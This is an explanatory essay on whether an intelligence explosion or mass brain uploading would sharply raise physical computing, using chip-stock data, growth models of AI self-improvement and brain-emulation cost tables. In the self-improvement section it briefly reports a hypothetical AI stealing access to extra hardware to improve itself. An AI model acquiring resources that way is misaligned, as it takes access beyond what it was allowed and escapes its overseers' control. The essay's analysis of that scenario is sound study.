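# How much more computing an intelligence explosion would use

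## What the claim says and how to measure it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI capabilities far faster than human researchers did. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass us at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

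Another hypothetical technology often discussed alongside it is an emulation, or upload, a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. The usual proposal is to scan a brain in very fine detail, use the scan to work out how its neurons connect and respond, and run the resulting model on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human being. But programs are easy to copy, so if it ever worked, one emulated person could be copied a million times as soon as there were enough computers to run the copies. On fast enough computers, they would also think faster than ordinary people.

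Both ideas imply that a civilisation's computing would rise abruptly, either because very capable AI runs fast or because emulated people multiply. If this is true, it matters for power grids and chip factories, and for a philosophical argument that a simulated civilisation would take too much computing to run once it got this far.

The unit of computing used here is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Chips can do arithmetic faster on less precise numbers, and AI mostly uses numbers stored in 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 2×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers at its peak.

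People also call the whole transition "the singularity", an older and much looser term. In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Anders Sandberg lists nine things it can mean, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and literally infinite progress. He rules out the last on physical grounds. He calls the energy needs of an intelligence explosion unclear. They are modest if superintelligence depends on smart insights, but could be very large if it takes an enormous search through data. Good's argument does not settle this, because it covers what the machines can do but not how many operations they need to do it.

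### Physical and effective compute

Much of the disagreement about the claim arises because people use "compute" for two quantities. Physical compute is the number of operations per second that a civilisation's machines carry out. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how much better software has become at using each operation.

Suppose a laboratory's data centre can run 1,000 AI researchers. Over a year, its programmers or the AI researchers find ways to do the same work with a tenth of the operations. The laboratory can now run 10,000 researchers on the same chips. Its effective compute has risen tenfold, while its physical compute and electricity bill are unchanged. Whether this counts as an explosion of compute depends on which kind of compute is measured.

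Effective compute is also the harder of the two to measure, because software gains differ from task to task. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. That fall reflects cheaper hardware and price cuts as well as better software. But even a factor of 9 is well above the rate at which the world adds chips, so for a given task, most of the recent gain in what AI can do per dollar probably hasn't come from more operations.

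The claim is about physical compute. The need for power stations and cooling systems and the cost of running a simulation depend on how many operations the hardware carries out, regardless of how efficiently the software uses them.

### Two ways to count the same operations

On the supply side, the total depends on power and on what the machines get out of it. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, writes it as a product:

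operations per second = f × P × η

P is the civilisation's total power in watts (joules per second), and f is the fraction of that power it uses for computing. Energy efficiency, η (eta), is the number of operations it performs per joule.

Because this is a product, growth factors multiply, and the same rise in computing can come from using more power or from doing more operations per joule. Epoch AI studied more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5× a year while their power needs doubled every year. That leaves only about 1.25× a year for η, so most of the growth came from using more electricity. Sandberg described an earlier period in which efficiency accounted for nearly all the growth. The world's general-purpose computing capacity was growing by 58% a year, but operations per joule were doubling every 1.57 years,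 or growing about 56% a year, so the energy that computing used hardly changed.

The demand side starts from what the machines are running:

operations per second = number of minds × speed × operations per mind-second

A mind-second is one second of thinking at the ordinary human pace. An emulation that runs ten times faster than a person gets through ten mind-seconds in each second of clock time, and needs ten times as much computing power. Least is known about the last term. Sharma cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second for the human brain. The figure for a language model is easier to calculate. Each token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly two operations per parameter in use, so a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 10^13 FLOP/s. Total computing use also includes training runs and ordinary work such as streaming video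 or processing payments.

Both formulas count the same operations, so they must give the same total. AIs cannot use more computing than existing machines can supply, but demand can easily exceed that supply. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated trends in the world's capacity for inference, which means running models that developers have already trained, and found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When demand outgrows supply, prices rise, users wait, or developers serve smaller models that need fewer operations per token.

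This is a difficulty for the simple version of the claim. Suppose AI researchers or uploads multiplied a hundredfold overnight. On the same hardware, each copy would run at a hundredth of the speed, unless someone had found a way to run it with a hundredth of the operations. Total physical compute would rise only if some machines had been idle. Showing that minds would multiply is therefore not enough to show that computation would rise, which also requires showing that f, P or η would change quickly.

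One use of computing can grow much faster than the total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, has recently been doubling roughly every month. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. Researchers' use can outpace the stock for a while if they take a larger share of the chips or if each task needs less computing, but it can't do so forever.

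### How much AI computing there is

Sharma's baseline for 2024 starts from world energy use. Humanity used about 620 exajoules of primary energy that year, or an average of 2×10^13 watts. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 47 gigawatts on average, so f for all data centres was about 0.24%. Sharma divides by 1.3 to remove the electricity used for cooling and power conversion. Only part of the rest did AI work. Nobody knows that share well, and he takes it to be between 5% and 30%. He then multiplies by 10^12 FLOP per joule, about a quarter of the peak 16-bit figure for Nvidia's B200 chip, because real workloads lose a lot to moving data and to idle time. The result is between 1.8×10^21 and 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s of AI-grade computing.

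Sharma's sixfold range relies partly on a guess and would be weak support on its own, but counting chips provides a check that uses almost none of the same inputs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts every kind of AI chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's chip table add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2024. At 2×10^15 operations per second each, their combined peak is 10^22 operations per second, near the top of Sharma's range. If the chips actually ran at 30 or 40% of peak, the true figure would be 3 or 4×10^21, well within the range.

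The power figures agree too. Five million chips at the H100's 700 watts draw 3.5 gigawatts, and Epoch AI says a site typically draws about twice as much as its chips. That makes 7 gigawatts, or 15% of all data-centre electricity, which is around the middle of Sharma's guess. His efficiency figure of 10^12 sustained operations per joule looks too high for 2024, perhaps by a factor of two, because by this count the installed chips could reach only about 1.4×10^12 at their peak after site overheads. He gives the figure for 2026 but applies it to 2024. The error is small compared with the uncertainty about AI's share.

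The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the last quarter of 2025. An indirect estimate for July 2026 comes from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which reports Epoch AI's finding that just over 60 very large data centres represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. That implies a total of about 44 million, with a peak of about 9×10^22 operations per second. The total is approximate because both inputs are rounded and some of the 60 sites are still under construction. In the same month, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put the power draw of AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's and still well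 under 1% of world primary power.

The stock grew from 5 million to 44 million in a little under two years, or about 3.3× a year. Epoch AI gives the same rate for the whole period since 2022 and found that the stock tripled in 2025.

There is some reason to expect the rate to fall. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) looks at the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which are additions to the total stock. These additions have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s. A stock made up of past additions eventually grows at the same rate as the additions. The stock is still growing faster than 2.5× a year because it was so small before the surge, but this effect fades as the stock grows. There are signs that growth in the additions has slowed further,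 but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown faster than AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted, and an intelligence explosion isn't needed to explain that growth. The forecast, written to accompany a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, has the stock growing 2.25× a year to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and more chips a factor of 1.65.

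Counts of peak operations can also miss hardware improvements. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared two measures of the same chips. Their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6× over the year, but their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, with no contribution from better software. Newer chips have much faster memory, for example, so their arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data. Part of the gap is therefore probably operations that older chips were capable of but never performed. If so, physical compute, meaning the operations actually carried out, has been growing somewhat faster than peak capacity.

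### What counts as a sharp rise

With a trend like this one, "much more computing than before" is far too weak a test. A stock of computing that triples every year grows 59,000-fold in ten years. Someone who correctly predicted in 2026 that AI would lead to tens of thousands of times more computation by 2036 would have predicted only that the existing trend would continue.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Growth in ten years |
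|---|---|---|
| 1.58× (general-purpose computing, in Sandberg's account) | 18 months | about 100-fold |
| 2.5× (recent growth in additions) | 9 months | about 9,500-fold |
| 3× (roughly the current stock) | 7.6 months | about 59,000-fold |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 10 billion-fold |

A rise is sharp only if physical compute grows clearly faster than the existing trend, which is currently about threefold a year. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line, and a sharp rise bends that line upward. The faster growth also has to last. In 2023, growth in the amount of compute being added sped up, but it was steady again within about a year. Finally, the total has to grow faster, not just one part of it. The compute used in training runs of the leading language models has grown by about 5× a year since 2020, but a single run uses only part of the world's compute.

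The mathematical sense of "singularity" is stricter than any of this, because it requires each doubling to come sooner than the last, so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If one doubling took eight months, the next four, the next two, and so on, there would be infinitely many within sixteen months. No physical stock can become infinite, but one could follow such a curve for a few doublings before something stopped it, and that would be enough to count as sharp.

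This is a demanding standard because the trend is hard to sustain. Sharma calculates that if all the world's 2024 primary power went into computers at 10^12 FLOP per joule, they would perform 2×10^25 FLOP/s. That ceiling is roughly 2,000 to 11,000 times his estimate of what was running in 2024, so he is right that physical capacity does not limit machine cognition today. But a stock that triples every year would reach the ceiling in seven to nine years. By about 2032, AI computing would need all the energy humanity now uses for all purposes, unless P or η had grown substantially. An intelligence explosion could therefore have very large effects on chips and energy and still only keep computing growing at its current rate.

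## Whether self-improving AI needs more computing

In Good's argument, each machine designs a better one. The better machine might get more thinking out of the same chips, run on faster chips, or run on more chips. These changes have very different effects on physical compute, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats them as separate feedback loops. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go.

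### Three feedback loops

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, training data and other non-hardware parts of AI, and the improved systems make the next improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures Nvidia's chips) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). The same factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows.

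Only the chip loops raise physical compute substantially. Physical compute is f × P × η, where P is a civilisation's power, f is the share of it used for computing, and η is the number of operations per joule. Better chip designs raise η. More chips allow a higher f, and if the robots also build power stations, P rises too. Effective compute rises by the same factor as physical compute. The software loop raises only effective compute.

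A small exception is software that keeps AI chips busier, which will raise physical compute too if the chips run at 30 or 40% of their peak. OpenAI described work of this kind in July 2026, including better load balancing and faster low-level code, and said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had made several of the improvements autonomously. Because no chip can exceed its peak, such software can multiply physical compute by at most about three, which is roughly a year's growth at the current rate.

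The loops also run at different speeds. By Forethought's estimates, training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Introducing a new chip technology into factories and then producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Forethought also expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have data on how they do it. It expects chip production to be automated last, because that requires capable robots. So the software loop, which adds almost no operations, could start earliest and run fastest.

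*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an AI that improves itself quickly "without the need to build new chip factories first", either by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware. Rented or stolen chips would add a lot to that AI's computing but hardly change the world's total, because most of them would already have been running for somebody else.

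### How research labour can grow on a fixed stock of chips

Recent models of the software loop adapt a 1995 model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the algebra. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. The rate at which software improves is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β is greater than zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Because β is positive, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time if the number of human researchers is fixed.

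Now suppose AI does the research as well as people do. The amount of labour then depends on how much compute there is, C, and how efficiently the software uses it:

L = C × A

Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If nobody adds any chips, δ × C^λ is a constant. Call it k, and write r for 1 + λ − β:

dA/dt = k × A^r

When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling of A takes the same time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which means that the labour each improvement adds outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

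Small differences in β matter a great deal. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months. If β is 0.4, then r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into 23 months. If β is 0.8, then r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes more than ten months.

The number of chips affects only k. A laboratory with twice as many chips would move along the same curve 1.5 times as fast (still with λ = 0.6), but buying more chips once can't turn a loop that slows down into one that speeds up.

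Under the equation L = C × A, if computing (C) is fixed, research labour (L) grows exactly as fast as software efficiency (A), and the number of operations does not limit that growth. In the demand formula (number of minds × speed × operations per mind-second), the number of minds times their speed rises by the same factor by which operations per mind-second fall, so total demand does not change.

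Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine an AI company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In their model, software improvements then raise effective compute a millionfold on the same chips. Using an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, they suggest that the company would end up with 30 million researchers, each far more capable than any person and thinking at 120 times human speed. The number of researchers multiplied by their speed would then be 4,000 times what it was at the start.

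Ord points out that, because A measures efficiency, the simple model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, while the AI researchers never become more intelligent. He suggests treating it as a rough lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more.

### Why the time each round takes matters

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an early version of the argument in 1985, and his version is about hardware. Computing speeds had been doubling regularly. Suppose that AI reaches the point where it can supply the labour behind this. Each doubling of chip speed then doubles the speed of the digital researchers, so they need half as long for the next doubling. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

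2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

In this model, chip speed becomes infinite by the end of year four. This would be an explosion of physical compute, unlike the one in the software model, because the researchers speed up only when their chips do more operations per second.

Ord objects that improvements come in rounds. In a differential equation, every tiny gain feeds back into the process at once, but a better chip doesn't help until someone has designed, manufactured and installed it. He calls the length of one round the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, however short, then only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite, even if every round squares the AI's ability.

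Improvement can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year, but the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. Ord proves that if the rounds shrink fast enough, the size of the improvement in each one hardly matters, and adding the same fixed amount every time is enough for a singularity.

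A minimum generation time greatly changes Solomonoff's example. If each round still doubled chip speed but took at least three months, chips would be 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed would then grow 16× a year. A minimum of one year seems more realistic for a loop that runs through chip factories, and speed would then only double each year. If the number of chips also grew 1.65× a year, as AI 2027 forecast, the world's stock of computing would grow 3.3× a year, which is no faster than it grows now.

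Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the scaffold around a model (the ordinary software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes the model good, and the gains would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. He expects growth at human speed, then an acceleration as AI shortens each generation, then a faster but steady exponential, and finally a plateau. The process could still be fast, since AI research at ten times its normal pace would make a decade of progress every year.

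### How much room there is to improve

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate how far each loop could go. They call it a rough research note, and its figures are orders of magnitude.

| Source of growth | Room left | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10^13 | Effective compute only |
| Chip technology | about 10^6 | Operations per joule (η) |
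| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 10^5 | Share of power used for computing (f) and total power (P) |
| Chip production, with solar power captured in space | a further 10^9 | Total power (P) |

The full list totals 33 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Twenty are physical, and the other 13 come from software and would need no extra operations. If the software estimate is roughly right, AI could do trillions of times more cognitive work on the hardware it started with.

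The physical figures come from fairly simple arithmetic. The limit for chip technology is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The estimate for chip production on Earth assumes that AI chips' share of the world's electricity, then 0.1 to 0.3%, could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power could increase the energy humanity captures about 3,000-fold. AI now draws tens of gigawatts, around 1% of the world's electricity, so it has already used up between half an order of magnitude and one order of magnitude of this room for growth.

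The software figure is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues assume that a human brain does 10^24 FLOP of computing in a lifetime of learning, and that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP. If an operation in GPT-6 is about as useful as one in the brain, its training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, which gives a range of 9 to 17, and use the midpoint of 13.

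Much of that addition depends on the argument that brains get too little data. Davidson and Houlden point out that a person has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, counting one per second. This is far too few by the rules of thumb for training language models, and fixing it might save a factor of 10 to 100,000. People also spend only a small part of their lives studying things relevant to their work, which gives another factor of at least 3 to 10. It isn't clear that rules of thumb for language models apply to brains.

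The figure of 10^29 FLOP was a guess made before GPT-6 existed, and it assumed that GPT-6 would be as far ahead of GPT-4 in training compute as GPT-4 had been of GPT-2. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 broke the pattern, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models. There seems to be no public estimate of their training compute, but the size of data centres limits it.

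Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that the largest site at the end of 2025 could complete just over 20 such training runs a month, and expected that number to more than double by the end of 2026. That is about 4×10^26 FLOP a month, rising to perhaps 10^27. Even at the higher rate, a run of 10^29 FLOP would take about eight years. A nine-month run, the longest that Epoch AI considers, would use about 10^28 FLOP at that rate.

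So unless OpenAI trained across ten or more of the world's largest sites at once, the assumption was at least ten times too high. With 10^28 FLOP, the midpoint for software falls from 13 to 12, and with 10^27 it falls to 11. This correction is small compared with the estimate's range, which spans eight orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden's later paper, which starts from 10^28 FLOP and an AI that can fully automate AI research, gives 6 to 16.

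### Whether the software loop is strong enough

Progress may not accelerate even if software has room to improve. Economists usually test whether it will by measuring how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If this ratio is above 1, progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden call the ratio r, but it is different from Ord's r. In the simple model, Davidson and Houlden's ratio equals λ/β, which exceeds 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β does.

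One estimate of how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers starts from computer vision, where the ratio was about 1.4. The figure rises to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 with improvements made after pretraining. Without new chips, researchers can't keep increasing the number of experiments they run, which lowers the ratio to 3, or keep finding tricks that work only at a new, larger scale, which lowers it to 1.7. Returns should also worsen as software gets closer to its limits, which leaves 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The two reductions for fixed hardware cut the ratio by more than half, which suggests that much of what looks like software progress has depended on growth in physical compute.

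With these numbers, they estimate about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into one.

Other estimates are also close to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion on fixed hardware needs both to improve fast enough. His central estimate is 3.45 for the first, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for the second, just above it. Both exceed the threshold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that the data are too noisy to treat this figure as a probability.

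In 37% of his model's simulations, AI becomes capable fast enough but efficiency lags behind. AI can then do nearly all the research, but each newly automated task spreads the same chips more thinly, and there are never enough copies of the AI to keep progress accelerating. A company in that position would have a reason to buy more chips.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop of AI improving AI was already sustaining itself. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the models had gained about 16 points. Even if that report is taken at face value, which is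 probably too generous, the gain is 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress wasn't yet accelerating by itself, though they think the gain per point is rising, and an average over the whole period would hide a recent jump.

There is plenty of evidence that AI's share of the work grew in 2026, most of it from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day by the second quarter as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on deciding what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Technical workers reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, in a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people tend to overestimate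 how much AI helps them, so the growth is more believable than its reported size.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The coding AI was using a larger part of the chips that OpenAI's research already had, which could slow the research down if experiments need those chips more.

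### Whether experiments would hold it back

An AI company's research needs computing both to run the AI researchers and to run the experiments that test their ideas. The equation L = C × A includes only the computing that runs the researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing for experiments among the things that might slow the software loop, and economists disagree about how much it would.

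The dispute is over the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. If σ is above 1, a laboratory short of chips can largely make up for the shortage by choosing its experiments carefully and running them at a small scale. If σ is below 1, the experiments it can run limit its research effort, however many AI researchers it has. An explosion on fixed hardware is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which few people believe.

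Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries during those years. If companies respond by buying a lot more computing per researcher, the two are substitutes. This test gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

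But the experiments that matter may be those close to the size of the largest models, and these became more expensive because the models grew faster than computing got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

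Neither result deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The problem is worse for the version with large experiments, because a constant ratio means that the number of such experiments a company could run never changed, and the model is meant to capture changes in that number, among other things.

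Davidson and Houlden set σ to exactly 1, a compromise in which thinking can always replace some experiments, but at a poor rate. They consider AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour rises 900-fold. With computing for experiments held fixed, their formula gives software progress only 15 times as fast. After looking at surveys of AI researchers and other estimates, they settle on a median estimate of 8 times. Something like this seems the most reasonable guess for now, which would mean that a shortage of chips takes away most of the benefit of the extra researchers but still leaves a large speed-up.

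If AI researchers can easily substitute thinking for experiments, AI can improve its own software quickly with little new hardware. Otherwise, progress is slower and needs far more hardware, because once AI labour is abundant, another AI researcher adds almost nothing while another chip adds a lot. A company would therefore spend whatever money it had on chips, and software would improve about as fast as the stock of chips allowed.

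Large training runs could have the same effect. Some algorithms help only when used with a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite findings that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5× a year at the largest scales but 1.5× at small ones. In an extreme case they sketch, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help until A reaches T, after which further improvements have no effect unless training compute increases.

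Software progress that can't accelerate by itself may still accelerate together with hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) works out the general condition. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by listing everything that accumulates (software, data, and the chips for training, for experiments and for running AI) and recording in a grid how strongly a 1% rise in each speeds up the growth of the others. Progress accelerates if the grid's dominant eigenvalue is above 1, which means roughly that a boost passed once around the whole system comes back larger than it started. Feedback loops that are too weak on their own can meet this condition in combination. In one important loop, better AI earns more or attracts more investment, and the company spends the money on chips.

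Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself once AI has fully automated it. The estimate rises to 75% with chip technology added and 90% with chip production as well, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. Each addition also increases physical compute and brings a longer delay. A single company can avoid some of the delay by outbidding other users for existing chips, but the world as a whole has to wait for new ones.

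## What mass uploading would cost in computation

A civilisation could also use more computing because it had more minds to run. With ordinary AI, programmers can use whatever software does a task in the fewest operations. They have less freedom with uploads, because an upload has to behave as one particular person would. Its software therefore has to reproduce whatever in that person's brain affects how they behave. Nobody knows how much detail that requires, and this causes most of the disagreement about how much computing an upload would need.

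### What a brain emulation has to compute

The standard technical account of uploading is the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which distinguishes a simulation, which only mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it didn't.

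Building an emulation doesn't require knowing how a brain thinks. It requires a list of the brain's parts, their connections, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. The computer stores the state of every part, works out its next state from its neighbours, and does this over and over. The cost is

operations per mind-second = parts × operations per update × updates per simulated second

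The answer therefore depends on what the parts are. The roadmap lists 11 levels of detail and estimates the processing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time at eight of them. The last column shows the electrical power each would draw at 10^12 FLOP per joule, Sharma's figure for 2026 hardware. A biological brain runs on about 20 watts.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Power |
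|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 kW |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10^18 | 1 MW |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10 GW |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 10 TW |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 100 TW |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 1,000 TW |
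| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 10^18 W |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 10^31 W |

Two of these figures don't match the roadmap's inputs. For level 4, the roadmap assumes 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which makes 10^19 operations a second, not 10^18. For level 5, it assumes 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond but multiplies by 10,000 time steps a second instead of 1,000 milliseconds, so the total should be 10^21, not 10^22. These corrections reduce the gap between the two levels from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100. Neither correction matters much, because the table spans 28 orders of magnitude.

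Which row applies depends on scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of what happens at much smaller scales. Physicists can predict how a laser behaves without following its individual atoms, but they can't do the same for turbulent water, because small eddies affect large ones. If the brain has scale separation at its synapses, an emulation can replace each synapse's chemistry with a simple rule. If it has none anywhere above the level of molecules, uploading is hopeless.

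In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though two participants thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Even between levels 4 and 6, the computing requirements in the roadmap's table differ by seven orders of magnitude.

Physics gives a reason to doubt that the lower rows are necessary. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* calculates from Landauer's limit that a 20-watt brain could erase only about 10^22 bits a second. A program that needed 10^25 operations a second would be following far more events than the brain could be using to process information by erasing bits. This suggests that level 6 and beyond would simulate the brain's chemistry more than its thinking. It doesn't prove it, because a computer operation isn't the same as an erased bit, and a simulation may have to follow events that carry no information to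 get the others right.

### Why the estimates disagree

At levels 4 and 5, the amount of computation depends heavily on how the program models each neuron. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical currents that flow through a neuron's membrane when it fires. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) estimates that their model takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. Izhikevich's own model has only two variables and takes 13. By his count, it also reproduces 21 features of real firing, compared with 19 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

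Simulating 10^11 neurons takes 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin-Huxley model and 1.3×10^15 with Izhikevich's. Both figures cover only the cell bodies. The roadmap suggests that an accurate model might divide each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, roughly one per synapse. If each compartment takes as much computation as a cell body, the totals rise to about 10^21 and 10^19 FLOP/s.

The hundredfold saving may not be real, though. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long found that the two models need about the same amount of computation when each uses time steps short enough to give accurate answers. According to Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), the claim that Izhikevich's model is more efficient had been widely accepted for more than a decade. If that claim is wrong, many estimates may repeat the error.

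Large simulations offer a check on these multiplications. In 2006, a group used one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers to simulate 22 million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with six compartments each. The roadmap gives 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is the machine's nominal speed divided by the number of neurons. But the machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so running in real time would have needed about 3 billion FLOP/s per neuron, or 3×10^20 for a human brain. This overstates the arithmetic needed, because real programs rarely reach a machine's nominal speed. However, the simulated neurons had only 500 synapses each, and simulating synapses took most of the computation, which pushes the estimate too low.

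Another group simulated 8 million Izhikevich neurons on a Blue Gene with 4,096 processors, only ten times slower than real time. If the two machines were about equally fast, each neuron took about 200 times less computing, even though it had 6,300 synapses. The second group had also worked hard to make its program efficient, so the simpler neuron model doesn't explain the whole saving. Still, the result suggests that people can save a lot of computing when they know what they can leave out.

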